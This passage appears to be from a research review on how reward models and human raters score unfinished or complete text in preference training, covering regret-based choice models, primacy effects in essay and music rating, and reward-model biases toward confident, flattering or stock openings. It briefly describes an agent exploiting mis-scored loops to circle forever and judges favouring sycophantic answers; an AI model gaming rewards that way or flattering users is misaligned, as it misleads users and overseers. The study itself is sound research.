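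Assuming regret also helped when there was little data. With roughly 18 to 90 human choices, an algorithm that assumed regret learned near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always learned it. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the partial-return algorithm, which otherwise did worse than random driving.

The participants knew the rules and the rewards, so they could predict fairly well what would follow a clip. The results are good evidence that people care where a clip ends, but weaker evidence that they compare it with perfect conduct, because people making any sensible forecast would favour many of the same paths.

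### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm learns something other than reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*:

A\*(situation, action) = Q\*(situation, action) − V\*(situation)

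Q\* is the expected total reward if the agent takes the action and then decides perfectly. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. If the algorithm learns the advantage exactly, using it as a reward leaves the best actions unchanged and speeds up learning, because each action's score already shows whether it was right.

However, small scoring errors can cause serious problems. Suppose the algorithm scores each of four moves around a block at 0.1, when none should score above zero. The van then gains 0.4 per lap and can score higher by circling forever than by making its delivery. If every loop has a negative total, the agent instead tries to end the run, even in tasks where it should keep going.

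Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned scores, adding them up as rewards and choosing the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the total scores around loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each run reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

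Standard chatbot training largely avoids this problem because it gives each response a single score and doesn't add scores across turns. A system that scored an answer sentence by sentence and added up the scores could have the problem. If each routine sentence scored 0.1 instead of zero, 50 unnecessary sentences would add 5 points to the total.

### When a choice mixes goals with beliefs

The regret formula assumes that people know what the best possible future is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace it with each person's own forecast, which may be wrong. They call the resulting score the *bootstrapped return*:

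score(clip) = Σ r in clip + V(end)

Someone who sees that the first car can't stop would score the two clips −5 and 1. Someone who wants the same thing but wrongly believes the car can still brake and reach its destination would score them 2 and 1, and would tend to choose the car that is about to crash.

An algorithm that assumes people's beliefs are correct could infer that the second person likes driving at walls. Marklund and Van Roy describe a similar error with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will favour moves to the left edge, and the algorithm may infer that the edge itself is valuable. In chess, the algorithm could learn to value capturing the queen for its own sake, although the person only wants to win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice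 to study this kind of confusion.

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to learn the rewards and the forecasts as separate functions. They tested this on two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs about whether a robot could pass through walls. After about 15,000 comparisons, the method recovered nearly the same rewards from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the forecasts influenced the choices more.

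Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the forecasts then cancelled out. Two different openings of an answer never leave the writer in the same place, so the reader's forecasts of the rest may not cancel out. Comparing finished answers removes those forecasts from the judgment, because nothing is left to forecast.

### Teaching raters what to compare

Developers could also try to change how people judge so that their choices fit the formula an algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to test this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They compared each method with a control group, and the table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended formula.

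| Method | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true rewards, which developers normally don't. Training is more practical, but regret is hard to calculate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning it and then learning a new game tired people out. Even without training, people's choices in the new game were closer to regret than to partial return, so training had less room to shift them.

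To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the actual outcome and what would follow. The question instead moved choices significantly towards regret.

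Except in the test that displayed the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people, so small effects would have been easy to miss. Still, the results suggest that the wording of instructions alone gives limited control over what people judge. Readers told to rate only the text so far may also consider the ending they expect.

### Which policy the rater has in mind

A forecast depends on who will act next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car arrives, the safe road is worth 8, and going over the edge is worth −100. A rater who imagines a perfect driver should choose the cliff road. If the actual driver has a 5% chance of going over, the cliff road is worth 4.5 on average, so the safe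 road is better.

In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' choices by priming them with different beliefs about an agent's abilities. They argue that raters should picture the agent's abilities after training, which are often less than perfect. In separate simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse results.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that raters imagine a clip continuing under the policy they are watching. Their formula sums the discounted rewards in the clip, the value of its last action under that policy, and a limited error. They argue that a person may not know the best possible behavior but can extrapolate from what is on the screen.

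The length of the clips then involves a trade-off. The error in the rater's forecast contributes at most

γ^(L−1) · ν

to the error in the estimated value of the policy. Here L is the number of steps in the clip, ν is the largest possible forecast error, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a clip of 5 steps leaves 96% of that error and a clip of 50 steps leaves 61%. But longer clips mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, which makes the estimate noisier. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the total viewing time, as this analysis predicts.

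The experiments don't test whether people can make such forecasts. In the robot tasks, simulated raters received the actual rewards from the rest of the run, up to a common time limit. In the language-model task, a toxicity classifier compared single sentences and made no forecast. Training on human feedback usually doesn't discount later rewards. Without discounting, a longer excerpt reduces the effect of a wrong forecast only if the extra text makes the forecast more accurate.

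### The imagined ending of a text

Neither partial return nor regret, applied literally, explains why readers prefer one opening to another. If all the reward arrives with the finished answer, as in the definition of a prefix's value, every opening has a partial return of zero. Regret hardly differs between openings either, because a perfect writer could finish almost any of them well. A reader with a clear preference is therefore probably rating the text so far, imagining how an imperfect writer would finish it, or both.

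That imagined writer may be very different from the language model. Suppose a reader compares two openings of a short story, one with an intriguing mystery and one with an ordinary family dinner. A skilled novelist would turn the mystery into a story worth 9 out of 10 and the dinner into one worth 7. The model's versions would score 4 and 6, because it rarely resolves its mysteries. A reader who imagines the novelist will choose the mystery, even though the model would write a better story from the dinner.

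A reader who imagines how a writer would finish the text is in the same position as a prefix scorer trained on one policy and used with another. Asking more readers reduces the random error in their forecasts, but if they all imagine a similar writer, it doesn't remove the error caused by the difference between that writer and the model.

None of these experiments with people used text, so the size of this gap is unknown. Researchers could measure it by asking readers how they expect an answer to end and comparing their descriptions with several completions from the model. They could also show some readers finished answers from the same model beforehand. If those readers predicted the final quality better than the others, part of the other readers' error came from wrong assumptions about how the model writes.

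## First impressions in verdicts on the whole

People who read a complete work could in principle revise their first impression of its opening. If they don't, their final verdict is a poor check on an early one, because both depend heavily on the opening. Psychologists call extra weight on early evidence a *primacy effect* and extra weight on late evidence a *recency effect*.

### Errors in the first or second half of an essay

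Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, looked for a primacy effect in a real one-hour essay exam for bachelor's students at Georgia's public universities. He took 20 student essays near the pass mark and made two versions of each. One had 16 errors, such as misspellings and sentence fragments, in the first half and three in the second. The other reversed this. Helpers copied the essays by hand onto official paper, and the organisers mixed them in with the real exams, so the 88 raters didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

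Three raters scored each version from 1 (fail) to 4. The table shows how many ratings of each kind the essays received.

| Errors mostly in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 13 | 42 | 5 | 0 | 1.87 |
| Second half | 10 | 33 | 15 | 2 | 2.15 |

The difference in means is statistically significant (p = 0.037). Essays with late errors got a merit rating of 3 or 4 in 28.3% of cases, compared with 8.3% for essays with early errors. Yet 16 of the 20 essays passed in each version. A pass required only two ratings of 2 or higher, and the position of the errors mostly affected whether an essay got a 2 or a 3, so it could hardly change the pass rate.

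Gardiner concludes that raters formed a first impression that later text rarely changed. Other explanations also fit the numbers. Raters working quickly through a stack may have skimmed the second half and missed the errors there. They may also have excused late errors because students in a one-hour test often run short of time.

In a second study, twelve experienced raters read 24 altered essays on a screen and, after each paragraph, rated the essay so far on a 40-point scale. Gardiner varied the position of the errors, the style of the introduction, and whether the essay followed its stated plan. In seven of the twelve combinations of these features, the ratings did not change significantly from the first paragraph to the last, although the error rate changed halfway through every essay.

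Averaging his results over all the combinations shows more movement:

| Errors mostly in | After paragraph 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21.1 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Second half | 23.7 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 22.8 |

The gap was 3.4 points after the second paragraph and 1.4 points at the end. Raters revised their views, mostly by raising their ratings of essays that improved. The remaining 1.4 points may have little to do with the order of the errors, because each essay appeared in only one version and essays differed a lot even when their treatment was the same. For example, average ratings for first paragraphs with a plain introduction and many errors ranged from 18.4 to 24.1. The first study is better evidence because it used both versions of every essay.

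In the third study, the same twelve raters scored portfolios of three essays, with each portfolio supposedly written by one student. Six portfolios mixed failing essays (level 1) with clearly passing ones (level 3). Those with one passing essay averaged 1.86, and those with two averaged 2.19. Portfolios of only level 1 essays averaged 1.19, and those of only level 3 essays averaged 2.81. If the raters had given each essay equal weight, the mixed portfolios would have averaged 1.73 and 2.27, close to their actual scores.

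The position of the odd essay had no significant effect on the scores. When a single passing essay came last, 5 of 12 raters failed the portfolio, compared with 3 of 24 ratings when it came earlier, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

The raters may have been so even-handed because Gardiner told them to suspend judgment until they had read everything, an instruction given only in this study. But separate essays are also easier to weigh against each other than two halves of one essay. Portfolio readers may be less fair without such tight control. Gardiner cites a 1993 study by Hamp-Lyons and Condon in which readers often settled on a score during the first or second of four texts.

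### A wrong passage at the start of a performance

Someone listening to a recording hears every bar, unlike a reader who skims an essay. Waddell, Perkins and Williamon (2018), in *Making an Impression*, had 42 musicians rate piano recordings continuously by moving a pointer on a 70-point scale. Two of the pieces, an étude and a waltz by Chopin, last just under two minutes and return to their opening material partway through. The researchers shifted about one bar of the right hand by a semitone, as if the pianist's hand had landed in the wrong place. They put this mistake either in the opening seconds or where the same passage returns. Each musician heard one version of each piece.

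| Performance | First rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Étude, no error | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| Étude, error at the start | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| Waltz, no error | 38.8 | 44.1 |
| Waltz, error at the start | 24.9 | 33.7 |

One bad bar at the start lowered the first rating by about 14 points, and the final rating was still 9 to 10 points lower. When the same mistake came at the return of the passage, ratings dropped sharply but recovered, and the final ratings did not differ significantly from those for the clean performance. An early mistake also made listeners decide faster. In the étude, they gave their first rating after 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 15.2 seconds for the clean version. An early mistake in a 27-second prelude had no significant effect, possibly because it was harder to notice.

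Waddell and colleagues suggest that the mistake may have made the rest sound worse, or that listeners may have kept a running average of what they had heard. They think the ratings support the running average, because the pointer's final position matched the overall mark that listeners wrote down afterwards. But a plain average would fall by the same amount wherever the mistake occurred. Listeners may have forgiven the later mistake because they had already heard the pianist play that passage correctly, as the researchers also suggest. The researchers compared each flawed version only with the clean one, so it is uncertain how much the effects of early and late mistakes differ.

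An earlier experiment gave partly contrary results. In *Eye of the Beholder*, Waddell and Williamon (2017) showed 105 people a video of a piano performance. In one version, the pianist walked on stage with his hands in his pockets and barely looked at the audience. Musicians' first ratings of this version averaged 34.9, and non-musicians' averaged 47.3. After 25 seconds of playing, the musicians' ratings no longer differed significantly from their final ones, which were similar to those for the normal entrance. Listeners may have easily disregarded the entrance because it wasn't part of the playing.

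The same experiment shows that a later fault can have a lasting effect. In some versions, the pianist lost his place midway through the piece and the music stopped for several seconds. The interruption lowered the final rating from 46.8 to 36.0 when his face showed frustration, but had no significant effect when he showed no reaction.

Early ratings can also be too low when work is unfamiliar. In the 2018 study, 30 of the musicians rated a piece by the twentieth-century composer Sophie-Carmen Eckhardt-Gramatté, which 28 of them had never heard. Among those who had started rating by 20 seconds, the average rose from 44.0 at that point to 52.5 at the end. The average took about 90 seconds to settle, compared with 30 seconds for a little-known Chopin piece of similar length. Waddell and colleagues suggest that listeners may at first have mistaken the unfamiliar dissonances for wrong notes. The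 early ratings look biased against an unfamiliar style, but the study included only one such piece, and the performance may have improved as it went on.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn developed their *belief-adjustment model* (1992) to predict when early evidence dominates and when late evidence does. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the model in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence, and the stronger the belief, the more a contradictory piece lowers it.

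Let S be the current belief, from 0 to 1, and let x be the strength of the new item, from −1 to 1. The updating rule is

S′ = S + β · (1 − S) · x, if the item is favourable

S′ = S + α · S · x, if the item is unfavourable

α and β set how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. Suppose both are 1, the belief starts at 0.5, and the person sees one favourable item of strength 0.4 and one unfavourable item of strength −0.4. The belief ends higher when the favourable item comes last. It falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58, whereas in the other order it rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42.

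The difference of 0.16 is the product of the two strengths, 0.4 × 0.4, so stronger conflicts should produce larger recency effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed this prediction and found that the recency effect persisted even after participants were trained. Order should make no difference when all the items point the same way, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors weighing evidence about a company's accounts.

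These examples assume that people update after every item. The model makes different predictions for people who judge only at the end. On a short, simple task, they start from the early evidence and adjust too little for the rest, which produces a primacy effect. On a complex task, holding everything in mind is too hard, so they update item by item, which produces a recency effect. When the series is very long, the model predicts that attention will fade, which shifts weight back towards the beginning.

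The music results contradict the model's prediction for people who rate as they go. In the model, each favourable item moves the current belief part of the way to 1, so the gap between a flawed performance and a clean one shrinks with every good passage. If each passage had a strength of 0.2, 41% of the gap would remain after four good passages and only 11% after ten. The effect of the early mistake should have nearly disappeared by the end, but it was the more lasting one.

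Gardiner's second study contradicts the model less strongly. According to the model, raters who scored after each paragraph should have ended up preferring the essays that improved, but those essays finished slightly behind. In his first study, raters gave one score at the end and penalised early errors more than later ones. The model can explain that result if marking an essay is a simple task, or a long one that tires the reader, but not if it is a short, complex one. The model doesn't specify in advance which kind of task essay marking is, so the result is a weak test of it.

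The model predicts more accurately when separate pieces of evidence support opposing sides. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence from a criminal case. People who rated the probability of guilt after every piece put it at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Those who rated it only after each side's full case showed no order effect, although the model predicts recency for complex tasks like this one. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) reports that older research on lists of words describing a person's character also found recency when people gave a rating after each word.

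Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe a proposal by Hastie and Park that predicts the opposite pattern: people who judge as the evidence arrives give more weight to what came first (primacy), while those who judge from memory give more weight to what came last (recency). That fits the musicians but not the people who rated the criminal evidence piece by piece, so the timing of the rating can't explain all the results.

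The type of evidence may matter more. In a trial, people expect the second side to answer the first. An essay or a performance comes from one person, and its opening is evidence of that person's ability. A rater may therefore treat a late slip as carelessness if the opening was good, but as typical if it was poor. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

Asking for ratings along the way can also change the final judgment. In an experiment by Sarnoff, people formed more extreme beliefs when they updated after each signal than when they received a summary of the same information. The ratings in the music experiments and in Gardiner's second study may therefore differ from those of people who read or listen without interruption.

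### Annotators comparing chatbot answers

None of these experiments used chatbot answers or measured how much of each text people actually read. An annotator who skims the second half of a long answer will give the opening extra weight even if they don't hold on to a first impression. Skimming can't explain the music result, but it could explain much of the essay result. The cause matters because telling annotators to suspend judgment won't help those who haven't read the ending.

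Gardiner's first study gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If we draw one rating at random from the essays with late errors and one from those with early errors, the late-error rating is higher 38% of the time, lower 18% of the time and equal 44% of the time. If we split the ties evenly, the essays with late errors would win about 60% of comparisons, although both versions contain the same number of errors. A reward model trained on such choices with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn to score the late-error versions about 0.42 higher. This calculation doesn't show whether actual reward models have this preference.

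The effect on annotators could be smaller, since they see two answers together and can reread passages. It could also be larger, since chatbot answers can be much longer than the test essays. Extra weight on the beginning will matter little if the two openings are similar in quality. It matters most when one answer opens well and gets worse while the other improves.

Giving the opening extra weight can be reasonable. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, a wrong first sentence may do more harm than a wrong detail at the end, because they may act on it without reading further. Researchers would need to decide how much an error's position should count before calling the annotators biased.

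Extra weight on the opening can also make an early score look like a better forecast than it is. By the part-whole formula from the discussion of early rejection, the quality of an answer's first half has a correlation of 0.71 with a verdict that weights both halves equally, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the second half. If annotators give the first half 70% of the weight, the correlation rises to 0.92. A prefix scorer that judged the first half perfectly would then seem to forecast the final verdict very well, even if it could predict nothing about the second half.

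Researchers could measure the effect of first impressions by placing the same factual error near the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical answers and recording how long annotators spend on each part. If only annotators who rush through the ending penalise late errors less than early ones, the main problem is incomplete reading. If careful readers do so too, developers could have annotators rate each section separately and combine the ratings with fixed weights.

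## Confident, flattering and formulaic openings

If a judge prefers features that usually appear in the first few words, such as a confident tone, a compliment to the user or a phrase like "Sure!", it could give worse answers higher scores early on. Researchers have measured many such preferences in reward models, model judges and people, but rarely with unfinished text. Some studies changed only the opening of a complete answer. Most compared complete answers in which the feature could appear anywhere.

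### Hedged and emphatic wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, to score replies that stopped just before the answer. The replies were to a question about a country's capital and were built from 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's". In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar cut-off replies and chose whether to rely on the answer to come or look it up themselves.

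| Opening | Mean reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, such as "The answer is" | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic, such as "I'm sure it's" | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged, such as "Perhaps it's" | −1.86 | 10% |

People treated plain and emphatic openings alike, but the reward model scored plain ones 3.2 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to preferring the plain opening 96% of the time, and the gap between emphatic and hedged openings corresponds to preferring the emphatic one 94% of the time.

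A low score for a hedge may be justified rather than biased. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. A fair forecast would therefore score hedged openings lower, but the experiment didn't include completions of the openings, so it can't show how much lower.

People can learn how reliable a given opening is. In another experiment, participants saw complete answers from an imaginary assistant over 50 rounds and were told after each decision whether it was correct. The questions were about obscure capitals, so the wording was almost their only clue. When emphatic answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five emphatic but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the remaining rounds, where the wording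 was reliable again, they made the right decision only 86% of the time. A third group, which saw five hedged but right answers instead, made the right decision 98% of the time in those later rounds.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at four preference datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the reward model. These contain complete texts in which the phrases could appear anywhere. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose emphatic texts less often than plain ones.

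These preferences are much smaller than the reward model's. Even if "8% less often" means 46% against 54%, a score gap of 0.16 would produce that difference, whereas the gap on the bare openings was 2.68. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference in its training data, or a hedge may affect the score more when no answer follows it. Scoring the same openings with answers attached would help distinguish these explanations.

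Model judges rank the three kinds of wording in the same order as the reward model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added emphatic or hedging phrases to complete answers and had five language models mark them right or wrong against a reference answer. Since the judges had the reference, the wording should have made no difference. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted GPT-4's answers.

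| Judge and answers | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, right answers | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, wrong answers | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, right answers | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, wrong answers | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

The smaller judge rejected about half of the correct answers when they contained a hedge. The larger judge's verdicts changed much less, and human judges went by correctness regardless of the wording. Many of the added phrases came at the start, as in "I'm not sure, but", and others came in the middle or at the end. The published results don't separate the phrases by position, so they apply to complete answers rather than to openings.

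Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence stated at the end of an answer. They told the reward model that answers should state a confidence from 0 to 10, then took two copies of the same answer and added a random high number (7 to 10) to one and a random low number (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently gave the copy with the high number a higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. An unfinished answer would not yet include this number, so the result doesn't directly show how confident openings affect scores. It also doesn't conflict with the preference for plain over emphatic wording, because the test compared high confidence with low confidence.

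Leng and colleagues repaired the reward model by training it further with this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(good, high) − r(good, low) ) − log σ( r(poor, low) − r(poor, high) )

Here r(good, high) is the score of the better answer with high confidence attached, and the other terms follow the same pattern. After this training, the model preferred low confidence on poor answers. The same fix would be harder for openings, because a scorer that reads "I'm certain it's" has no answer yet to check the confidence against. It can only learn how often such openings lead to good answers.

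All these measurements date from 2024. The difference between the two Llama judges suggests that stronger models may be less sensitive to hedges, at least when they have a reference answer to check against.

### Flattery and agreement

The evidence on flattery comes entirely from complete answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, started with 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting should cancel out. Three people, four reward models and three model judges compared each pair.

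The model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often.

Despite the similar rates, people and reward models often disagreed about individual answers. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority in 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if two judges chose at random. When Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra examples in which the sycophantic answer loses, the disagreement rose to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did.

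In the paper's sample answer, the flattery begins with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and continues through the next sentences. The experiment can't show whether the judges responded to the opening or to the later praise. A simple test would be to score a version with the compliment only in the first sentence.

Human preference data also modestly favour answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The model also classified the user's claim, using categories such as valid, invalid and contested. On 299 test cases, it matched the human majority 92% of the time when judging whether an answer's agreement was inappropriate.

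The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
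| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Excluding those ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, this preference is stronger for valid claims than for invalid moral ones, as one would expect if people mostly reward agreement when it is appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, worryingly, it is strongest for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers from competing models, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences in who judges and what they judge affect the result.

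The answers in these datasets differ in many ways besides agreement, so the gaps are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the rewritten pairs. Still, neither study found a human preference close to the model judges' 75–85%, so imitation of human taste alone seems unlikely to explain the judges' behaviour.

An opening such as "You're right" can be a good or bad sign, depending on whether the user's claim is valid. Suppose 80% of these openings follow a valid claim and lead to a good answer 90% of the time, while the other 20% follow an invalid claim and do so only 20% of the time. A scorer that ignores the claim would give them all 0.76, which is right on average but underrates the openings that follow valid claims by 0.14 and overrates the rest by 0.56. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a similar danger in training, where a model rewarded for agreeing with many valid claims may learn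 that agreement is good in general.

### "Sure!" and other stock phrases

Reward models may also favour exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) counted them anywhere in complete answers, so its results don't isolate the opening. The reward model FsfairX picked the better of two answers 90.8% of the time when the better one had more exclamation marks, but only 71.1% of the time when it had fewer. A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 97.9% and 90.7%.

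Their correction, CIRM, works inside the reward model. It looks for artificial neurons whose activity rises or falls with a feature such as the number of exclamation marks, and holds each one at its median value. It does this for five features at once (length, paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text) and changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

The correction had very little effect on exclamation marks. FsfairX's accuracy on the harder pairs rose from 71.13% to 72.16%. The published percentages imply 97 pairs, so the gain amounts to one more pair judged correctly. A smaller reward model didn't improve at all on such pairs. Subtracting a length penalty, which ignores punctuation, raised FsfairX's accuracy to 77.3%. Much of the apparent preference for exclamation marks may therefore be a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more of them.

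CIRM also takes its measurements after the last token of a complete answer. A reward model's neurons may behave differently when the text stops after "Sure!", so correcting early scores would require finding the relevant neurons and their medians again, using openings instead of complete answers.

Sentences about identity provide the clearest evidence that an opening alone can change a score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I am a woman." before a complete answer and changed nothing else. They trained a reward model on advice from a legal forum on Reddit, using readers' votes as preferences. The model ranked an answer with "I am a woman." above the same answer without it in 98.8% of cases. With "I am a man.", the figure was 93.0%.

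A preference this consistent can still be weak, because the percentage measures how often the sentence wins, not by how much. Adding "I am a woman." decided nearly every comparison between identical answers, but it changed far fewer results when the answers differed in quality. Without the sentence, the reward model picked the better answer about 79% of the time. Adding it to only the worse answer lowered this by 18 points, to about 61%, and adding it to only the better answer raised it by 9 points.

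Reward models trained on four Reddit forums preferred answers with the sentence "I am a woman." to answers without it, while models trained on Anthropic's conversations, where a machine wrote the answers, had the opposite preference. The underlying language models had each shown a different pattern before this training, so the datasets were probably the main source of the bias. A stock opening that raises an answer's score with one reward model may therefore lower it with another.

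Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding training examples with randomly chosen identity sentences in front of both answers, without changing which answer was preferred. After this training, the reward models mostly ignored the sentences, with little loss of accuracy. Training with sentences about race also reduced the effect of sentences about gender, though less than training with gender sentences did.

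### Scoring every possible one-word answer

An opening can be as short as one token, and there are few enough tokens to test them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments and pieces of computer code.

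The reward models disagreed widely. One ranked "LOVE" first, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. In a related test with thousands of names and concepts, the average Kendall correlation between two reward models' rankings was 0.55. The average correlation between a reward model's ranking and one based on people's votes on a website was 0.29.

Common words also tended to score higher, and did so in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing ever. But common words are also more positive on average. After a correction for that, the effect remained clear in only two models for the "best" question and in eight for the "worst" question. A reward model might therefore favour familiar openings simply because they are familiar, but the strength of the effect varies a lot with the question.

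These replies are complete answers because the question asks for one word. "Sure" would be a useless reply to it, though it could harmlessly begin a longer answer to another question. Researchers could still use the same method to test openings by asking an ordinary question, scoring each plausible first token, and comparing that score with the average score of finished answers that begin with the token. With 20 first tokens and 50 completions of each, this would take 1,000 finished answers per question.

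### Moving a flaw from early to late

A judge might also give more weight to the beginning of an answer than to the end, whatever the beginning contains. The nearest evidence is that Qi and colleagues' reward models had about the same total accuracy after training on the first 40% of each answer as after training on the full text. On one dataset, though, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on chat and rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning. The overall pattern was similar with answers that people had written, where total accuracy was 70.1% with the full text, 69.9% with the first 40% and 67.1% with the first quarter.

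This shows that the beginnings contain much of the information that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, but not that anyone gives the beginning too much weight. If good answers are good throughout, the last 40% might work just as well. Qi and colleagues kept only beginnings, so their experiments can't rule this out.

A direct test would move a flaw from early to late in an answer, as Gardiner did with essays and human raters. A search found no such test of reward models or model judges. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) comes close. It changes one number in a mathematical solution to see whether a judge notices, but always between 40% and 70% of the way through, so that the judge can't find the error by checking only the first or last step.

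Research on "position bias" in model judges usually concerns which of two answers the judge reads first. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on every criterion, from relevance to safety. In *BayesJudge* (2026), by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, 794 times and whichever came first once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little preference. These results don't show whether the position of a flaw within an answer affects the judgment.

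The missing test would be easy to run on answers made of independent points, such as ten facts about a country. Researchers could put the same false statement in second, fifth or ninth place, shuffle the true statements and score every version. A mathematical proof would be less suitable, because an early mistake can invalidate everything after it and may deserve a larger penalty.

### From a taste to an early-score bias

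Measuring how much a reward model favors a confident tone in complete answers doesn't show how much it favors that tone in openings. For example, if the model adds 0.5 to the score of a confident finished answer, it might add the same 0.5 when it sees only the opening, so that the early and final scores agree. It might add 1.0 to the opening, when it has little else to go on, and the early score would then exceed the final one by 0.5. Or it might add only 0.2, because a short opening contains few signs of confidence, and the scores of confident answers would rise as the text grew.

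The identity sentences determined the outcome of nearly every comparison between otherwise identical answers, which gives some reason to suspect that openings matter more when there is less other text. But those answers were also complete, and a sentence about identity differs from a confident tone.

Researchers could start with the bare openings that Zhou and colleagues used, complete each one once with the right capital and once with a wrong one, and score the results with the same reward model. Without an answer, plain openings scored 5.9 points higher than hedged ones. If the gap stays near 5.9 with the answer in place, the model penalizes hedging about as much in finished answers as in openings. If it shrinks to 1, most of the penalty applies only when the answer is missing. To find out how large a penalty hedged openings deserve, the researchers would also need to let a language model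 finish them and check how often it names the right capital.

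## What selecting on early scores rewards

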